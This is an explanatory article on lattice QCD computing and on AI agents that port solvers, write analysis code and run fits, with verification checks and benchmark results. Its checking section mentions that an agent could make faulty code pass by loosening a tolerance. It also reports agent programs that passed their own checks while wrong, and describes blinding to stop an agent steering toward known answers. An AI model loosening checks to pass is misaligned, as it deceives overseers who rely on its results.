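More configurations help little because the noise grows exponentially relative to the signal. For two nucleons, the signal-to-noise ratio scales roughly as √N exp[−2(M_N − 1.5M_π)t], where N is the number of configurations and t is the time separation. The exponent is twice that for one nucleon. With real particle masses, ten times as many configurations would extend a two-nucleon signal by only about 0.16 fm. Bulava and colleagues estimate that a single operator would need 4 to 10 fm to isolate the lowest state, but the signal is already poor at about 2 fm. The energy that reveals the force between the nucleons is also only about 0.1 percent of the total. Better operators or a direct reduction in noise would therefore help more than faster sampling alone.

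Each new configuration also needs its own propagators. Detmold and colleagues calculated about 21 million of them, or roughly 1,300 per configuration.

The computer then combines the propagators in a step called contraction. It matches every quark that one operator creates with a quark of the same kind that the other removes, in every possible way. A proton has two up quarks and one down quark, which allows two matchings. A deuteron has three of each, which allows 36, and a helium-4 nucleus has six of each, which allows 518,400. Physicists can avoid much of the repetition, but they need these sums for every pair of operators. In their two-nucleon study, Bulava and colleagues used up to 21 operators for one type of state, giving a matrix with 441 entries.

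Three-particle states make the calculations harder. The Roper resonance, the lightest excited state of the proton, has been known since 1964, but Morningstar still considers it a challenge for lattice QCD. Operators made of only three quarks tend to produce a state near 2,000 MeV instead of the Roper's roughly 1,400 MeV. Morningstar expects a definitive study to need large boxes, operators for a nucleon with two pions, and a three-particle version of Lüscher's method. *Three-particle scattering amplitudes from lattice QCD* (Sharpe, 2026) reviews recent progress on that version, which requires solving integral equations after finding the energies. In his 2022 talk, Detmold warned that the computing demands of contractions "increase rapidly" for such systems and that physicists would need help from computer scientists.

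## AI agents that run the calculations and write the code

Lattice physicists spend much of their time writing programs, adapting them to each new supercomputer, running thousands of jobs and keeping track of the results. Two of the four lines of work in the March plan would have AI agents do part of this work, and a third would use AI to extract more information from stored data. None of the three deals with critical slowing down directly, but faster programs would shorten every update and every propagator calculation.

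### FemtoMind and the American Science Cloud

A study may generate gluon fields on one supercomputer, calculate propagators on a second and analyze the results on a third. Lersch (2026), in *AmSC and Nuclear Physics at Jefferson Lab*, lists the tasks to coordinate: moving data, using the machines efficiently, recording where each result came from and making expert decisions. Jobs can also fail because a file does not arrive, a processor breaks down or a solver does not converge. An ordinary script can restart a job but handles only failures its programmer expected. An agent could read the error message, inspect the files and choose a response.

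The team planned to build on an existing project called FemtoMind. According to Lersch, FemtoMind's agents would manage jobs across several machines, restructure and speed up lattice programs, and connect QCD software to experimental data.

Only descriptions of FemtoMind seem to be public. Fermilab's *Collaborative project opportunities in the Genesis Mission* describes an agent system still under development, and a Fermilab article from March 2026 uses the future tense. Lersch's slides from May include a chart of speedup against successive code changes, but don't identify the program or machine. There appear to be no published figures for how many jobs the agents have run, how often they recovered from failures or how much staff time they saved. The MIT slides cite FemtoMind as proof that the team was ready for a large grant, but outsiders can't easily judge that claim without such figures.

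The most concrete plan is in *AI for Nuclear Physics*, a February 2026 presentation by a Jefferson Lab group under Robert Edwards, the lab's contact for FemtoMind. Theory staff would use OpenAI's and Google's models to help turn their programs into tools that a chatbot can call. The chatbot would then run calculations on the lab's supercomputers. The group had planned to spend part of 2026 on new sampling algorithms for lattice theory, but proposed redirecting the project toward agents.

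FemtoMind runs within the American Science Cloud. According to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), the platform's users in May could reach commercial AI models through a gateway and submit jobs remotely to the department's computing centers at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne. They could do only limited work with files at those centers.

At that time, only the department's laboratories had access. This would be a problem for a university-led project, but the July award winners have access to the Genesis platform, which suggests that the department has since relaxed the rule. The three centers also do not include the dedicated lattice computers at Jefferson Lab, Fermilab and Brookhaven, where the team planned to do much of its work, so agents would need another way to reach those machines.

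### Why lattice software is hard to move

Lattice physicists have spent decades tuning packages such as Chroma, CPS and QUDA to particular supercomputers, with much of the effort going into moving data. Grebe (2026), in *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software*, explains that a modern processor can do about 10 to 30 arithmetic operations for every byte it fetches from memory. Applying a common form of the Dirac matrix to one quark field takes only about 1 to 2.5 operations per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Solvers for this form of the matrix have typically reached only about 10 percent of a processor's top speed.

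Programmers reduce the waiting by reusing data while it is still in the small, fast memory close to the processor. The best way to do this depends on the chip, so a program that runs well on one machine may run poorly on another. Large grids also span many processors, which must exchange the values at their shared edges each time the program applies the matrix.

The Python toolkits that most AI researchers use handle much of this tuning automatically, but only for standard neural networks. According to Kanwar and colleagues, running networks with built-in gauge symmetry on tens of thousands of processors would take considerable re-engineering.

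Small groups of physicists maintain the lattice packages. Aarts and colleagues report that even minor updates to a supercomputer's software regularly stop the packages from compiling or make them crash. People who can fix this are also in demand elsewhere. Manufacturers also increasingly design new chips for the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, which is a problem because many steps of a lattice calculation need high precision.

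Some developers use Kokkos, a software library that lets the same source code run on different kinds of processor. Agents could instead rewrite the code for each machine. The team is well placed to test this because Peter Boyle of Brookhaven and Kate Clark of NVIDIA are leading developers of two major packages, Grid and QUDA. The team planned to give its industry partners no Genesis money, so NVIDIA would have to pay for its share of the work. The company has a commercial reason to do so, because good lattice software makes its processors more attractive to supercomputer centers.

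### Porting a solver and checking the result

Suppose an agent has to move the solver for the quark equation, Mψ = η, to a new processor. It could work as follows:

1. The agent reads the old program and writes a version of the Dirac matrix, M, for the new processor.
2. It compiles the program and solves the equation on a small grid.
3. It runs a set of checks and corrects the code until every check passes.
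4. It tries changes that might make the program faster, and repeats the checks after each one.

The simplest check is the residual, which measures how well the solution satisfies the equation:

r = |η − Mψ| / |η|

Grebe's tests, for example, used a precision of 10⁻¹⁰. But if the agent has made a mistake in M, the solver can accurately solve the wrong equation. The computer should therefore also calculate the residual with the old program's M. The relative error in ψ can also be much larger than the residual r, up to r multiplied by the condition number of M, which measures how strongly the solution can magnify small errors. If that number is 10⁵, the relative error in ψ could be as large as 10⁻⁵ even with a residual of 10⁻¹⁰.

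Gauge symmetry provides another check. The computer rotates the color axes at random at every grid point, adjusts the links and the source to match, and solves the equation again. Apart from rounding error, the new ψ should equal the old ψ with the same rotations applied. This test usually exposes code that applies a link matrix in the wrong direction.

If the solver is part of HMC, the simulated motion must also be reversible, because HMC's accept-reject test is exact only for reversible motion. To check this, the computer runs the motion forward, reverses all the momenta and runs it again for the same time. The field should return to its starting point. It may fail to return if the solver stops early and starts each solution from the previous one, because the solver's small errors then depend on the direction of the motion.

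Finally, the computer runs the old and new programs on the same configuration and compares the numbers. They should agree to within rounding, but they will not match in every digit because different processors add numbers in different orders. Programmers can also set every link to the identity matrix, for which theorists know the exact answer.

| Check | Example of an error it can catch | Example of an error it can miss |
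|---|---|---|
| Residual | The solver stops too early | A mistake in M itself |
| Gauge symmetry | A link matrix points the wrong way | The wrong quark mass |
| Reversibility | Solver errors depend on earlier solutions | The wrong action |
| Old program or exact answer | A wrong mass, sign or normalization | A mistake outside the cases compared |

An agent can run all these tests without help, but people should choose them and keep the agent from changing them. Otherwise, the agent could make a faulty program pass by loosening a tolerance.

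### What agents have done with lattice programs

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have tested a language model on the speed-tuning step, using QUDA. In *Record-Remix-Replay*, Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2026) chose the part of the multigrid solver that takes the most time, a function several hundred lines long. The model proposed new versions of the code, and a separate search adjusted the compiler settings for each one. To check speed and output quickly, they replayed a recording of the function's inputs instead of running all of QUDA.

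After 108 minutes, the search had made the function 1.33 times faster on an AMD processor. The best version loads each input value once and reuses it, while the original loaded some values repeatedly. In a full run on 64 processors, computing time fell by 28.4 percent, excluding the time to load data and shut down. A speedup of 1.33 cuts the function's running time by only 25 percent, so the function probably improved more in the full run than in the isolated test. Nichols and colleagues estimate that a standard search, which runs the whole program for each candidate, would have taken 42 hours.

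Grebe used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to implement qc, a new library of multigrid solvers. It solves the quark equation for many sources at once, so the processor can use each link matrix several times after fetching it. On a 32³×48 grid, qc reached 53 percent of the processor's top speed on a Brookhaven computer that Boyle had designed for lattice work, and 24 and 29 percent on two other machines. On a 64³×128 grid, it reached 47 percent on the Brookhaven computer and 18 percent on each of the others. Grebe validated the results with established packages and is now moving qc to graphics processors.

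The speed of qc is evidence that an expert can produce very good lattice code with an agent's help. It does not show how much the agent contributed, because the main ideas for speeding up the solver came from people, and Grebe does not report how long the work would have taken without AI.

The largest test of agents that write lattice code comes from Shanghai. In *LQCDMaster*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 70 tasks in plain English, each to write a program that calculates a particular quantity. They ran the programs on a 24³×72 grid and compared the results with those from expert-written programs. They counted two results as an exact match if they differed by no more than about 10⁻¹².

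| Quantity | Tasks | Exact matches with GPT-5.4 | Exact matches with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Expert's time | Agent's time with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loops of links | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 hour | 3.5 minutes |
| Particles created and removed at a point | 20 | 20 | 16 | 2 hours | 4.0 minutes |
| Particles with separated quarks | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Mesons hit by a current | 13 | 13 | 7 | 4 hours | 6.2 minutes |
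| Baryons hit by a current | 15 | 10 | 13 | 8 hours | 10.9 minutes |
| All | 70 | 63 | 56 | | |

Seven of GPT-5.4's programs gave results that didn't match the experts', but three of these differed only in sign convention. The other four, all for baryons, were wrong even though they ran without errors and passed the agent's own checks. Only the comparison with the experts' results revealed the mistakes. For a new quantity, there is no expert program to compare against, so a physicist would need another way to find such mistakes. One option would be to compare programs from different models, since GPT-5.4 did worst on baryons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on mesons.

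LQCDMaster calls an ordinary program, rather than relying on the language model, for the most error-prone algebra. The program lists every valid pairing of the quarks in a correlation function, with the right sign for each. The calculation for a triton, a nucleus with one proton and two neutrons, has 2,880 terms. A physicist can review the agent's plan before the agent writes any code.

Gao and colleagues found that these additions mattered. Claude Code, given the software's documentation but not the lattice tools, produced no working program for any of the 20 simplest particle tasks. Grebe's experience was different, but Grebe is an expert who could guide the agent, while the benchmark tested whether the agent could work from a short request.

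*Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) shows what such guidance involves. Lundstrum, who works at Columbia, one of the universities on the project's March list, used Claude for pen-and-paper calculations in lattice physics. Physicists need conversion factors to combine lattice results with the theory of quark decays. They calculate these factors with perturbation theory, a step-by-step method that works at high energies. Lundstrum split the work into small tasks and had Claude write a short program for each, using established algebra software where possible.

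The first calculation had only 12 diagrams, each representing one way for the particles to interact. Lundstrum applied four overall checks, including whether the remaining infinite terms were independent of the choice of gauge, and each check exposed a problem. Each time, Claude had made a wrong assumption where the instructions were not strict enough, such as using four-dimensional algebra in some steps and a different number of dimensions in others. Claude made very few of the typing and algebra mistakes that people make, but it often wrote its own routines despite instructions to use tested ones.

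Once the checks passed, the results agreed completely with those of a collaborator who had not used Claude. A new agent given the same instructions and code then completed a similar calculation, for a rare type of nuclear decay, within hours. Lundstrum could rely on the final checks because this kind of calculation has many built-in consistency conditions, more than most stages of a lattice analysis have.

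### Petabytes of shared data

The last line of work deals with existing data from lattice groups, which store configurations, some quark propagators and the correlation functions calculated from them. A computer usually stores each link as a full 3×3 complex matrix, or 18 real numbers, so the four links at each grid point take 72. At eight bytes per number, a configuration on a 64³×128 grid takes about 19 gigabytes.

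A quark propagator from a single point takes up about 77 gigabytes, four times as much as a configuration, because it contains a 12×12 complex matrix for every grid point. Jefferson Lab (2024) gives typical figures of about 1,000 configurations and hundreds of propagators for each. The configurations would fill about 19 terabytes, but even 100 propagators for each would fill 7.7 petabytes. Groups therefore have to choose between storing propagators and recalculating them. Correlation functions are tiny, but they can be used to answer only the questions that the original group had in mind.

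Groups share their configurations through the International Lattice Data Grid, which links storage sites in different regions with a common catalog. Its European members are modernizing the grid and want to include other kinds of data. Fermilab is building a storage platform that shares its catalog with the American Science Cloud.

Moving one petabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days. It is often better to send the program to the data, analyze each part where it is stored and combine the much smaller results. The team's plan for data spread over several sites probably involves something like this.

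AI could reduce the number of expensive measurements. A network can learn to predict a quantity, O, from others that are already in storage. To remove the bias in its predictions, P, physicists measure O itself on a small random sample of the configurations:

⟨O⟩ ≈ average of P over all configurations + average of (O − P) over the sample

This remains correct even if the network predicts poorly, provided that the sample was not used in training. Suppose there are 1,000 independent configurations, 100 of them in the sample, and the prediction errors have 5 percent of the variance of O. If these errors are unrelated to the predictions, the result is about as precise as 700 direct measurements.

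A more ambitious idea is a foundation model, a large network that researchers train on varied data and then adapt to many tasks. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* suggests training one on correlation functions from many particles, lattice spacings and box sizes, but describes a framework for doing so as largely undeveloped. In *Preparing QCD Data for Foundation Models* (2025), Brookhaven National Laboratory proposes, with four other laboratories, to prepare lattice results and collider data for such models. The data need preparation because researchers can't use a correlation function without a record of the quark masses, operators and sign conventions behind it.

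### Choices that the standard checks do not settle

Once the programs work and the data are ready, physicists still have to decide how to analyze the data. They choose how many heavier states to allow for in a fit, which formula to use for the continuum limit and which time steps to include. Heavier states distort the early time steps, and noise obscures the late ones. Several choices may fit the data well but give different answers, even though every program is correct.

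In *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD*, Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave such decisions to an agent called PhysMaster. The Collins–Soper kernel describes how the sideways motion of quarks inside a particle appears to change with collision energy. Starting from existing correlation functions, PhysMaster chose the fits, did the extrapolations and produced a result in a few hours. Tan and colleagues say this work normally takes months.

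The result agreed with earlier lattice calculations, but the test was not blind. PhysMaster had collected earlier results before it started and compared its own answer with them at the end. Its result was more stable at large distances than direct calculations, partly because it fitted the data with an assumed formula. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the result therefore depends on the choice of formula.

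*LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. The system calculates how quarks share the momentum of a fast-moving particle, and its developers include physicists at Fermilab, Argonne and Brookhaven. Ordinary programs do all the numerical work. The language model helps plan the analysis, recommends settings such as fit ranges and reviews the results, but it cannot change the numbers.

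The system also limits the model's choices. In one step, for example, the fit may use only data from distances of at least 0.5 fm. If none of the suggested ranges fits well enough, the program prompts the model for more. After several failures, it keeps the best range and adds a warning to its report. The model's recommended settings may differ between runs, so users need to save them to repeat the analysis exactly. They can also run the analysis with alternative settings and include the spread of the results in the error bar.

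He and colleagues reproduced four published analyses, with consistent results. This is good evidence that the whole chain of programs works, but weaker evidence of the agent's judgment, because the team already knew the answers and the accepted methods.

Lattice physicists could test an agent's judgment more strictly by hiding the answer. When a result is proportional to the data, as the quark contribution to the muon's magnetism is, they can multiply the data by a secret number and reveal that number only after the agent has fixed all its choices. The agent then cannot steer its analysis toward a published value. Some groups that calculate this contribution already do this with human analysts.
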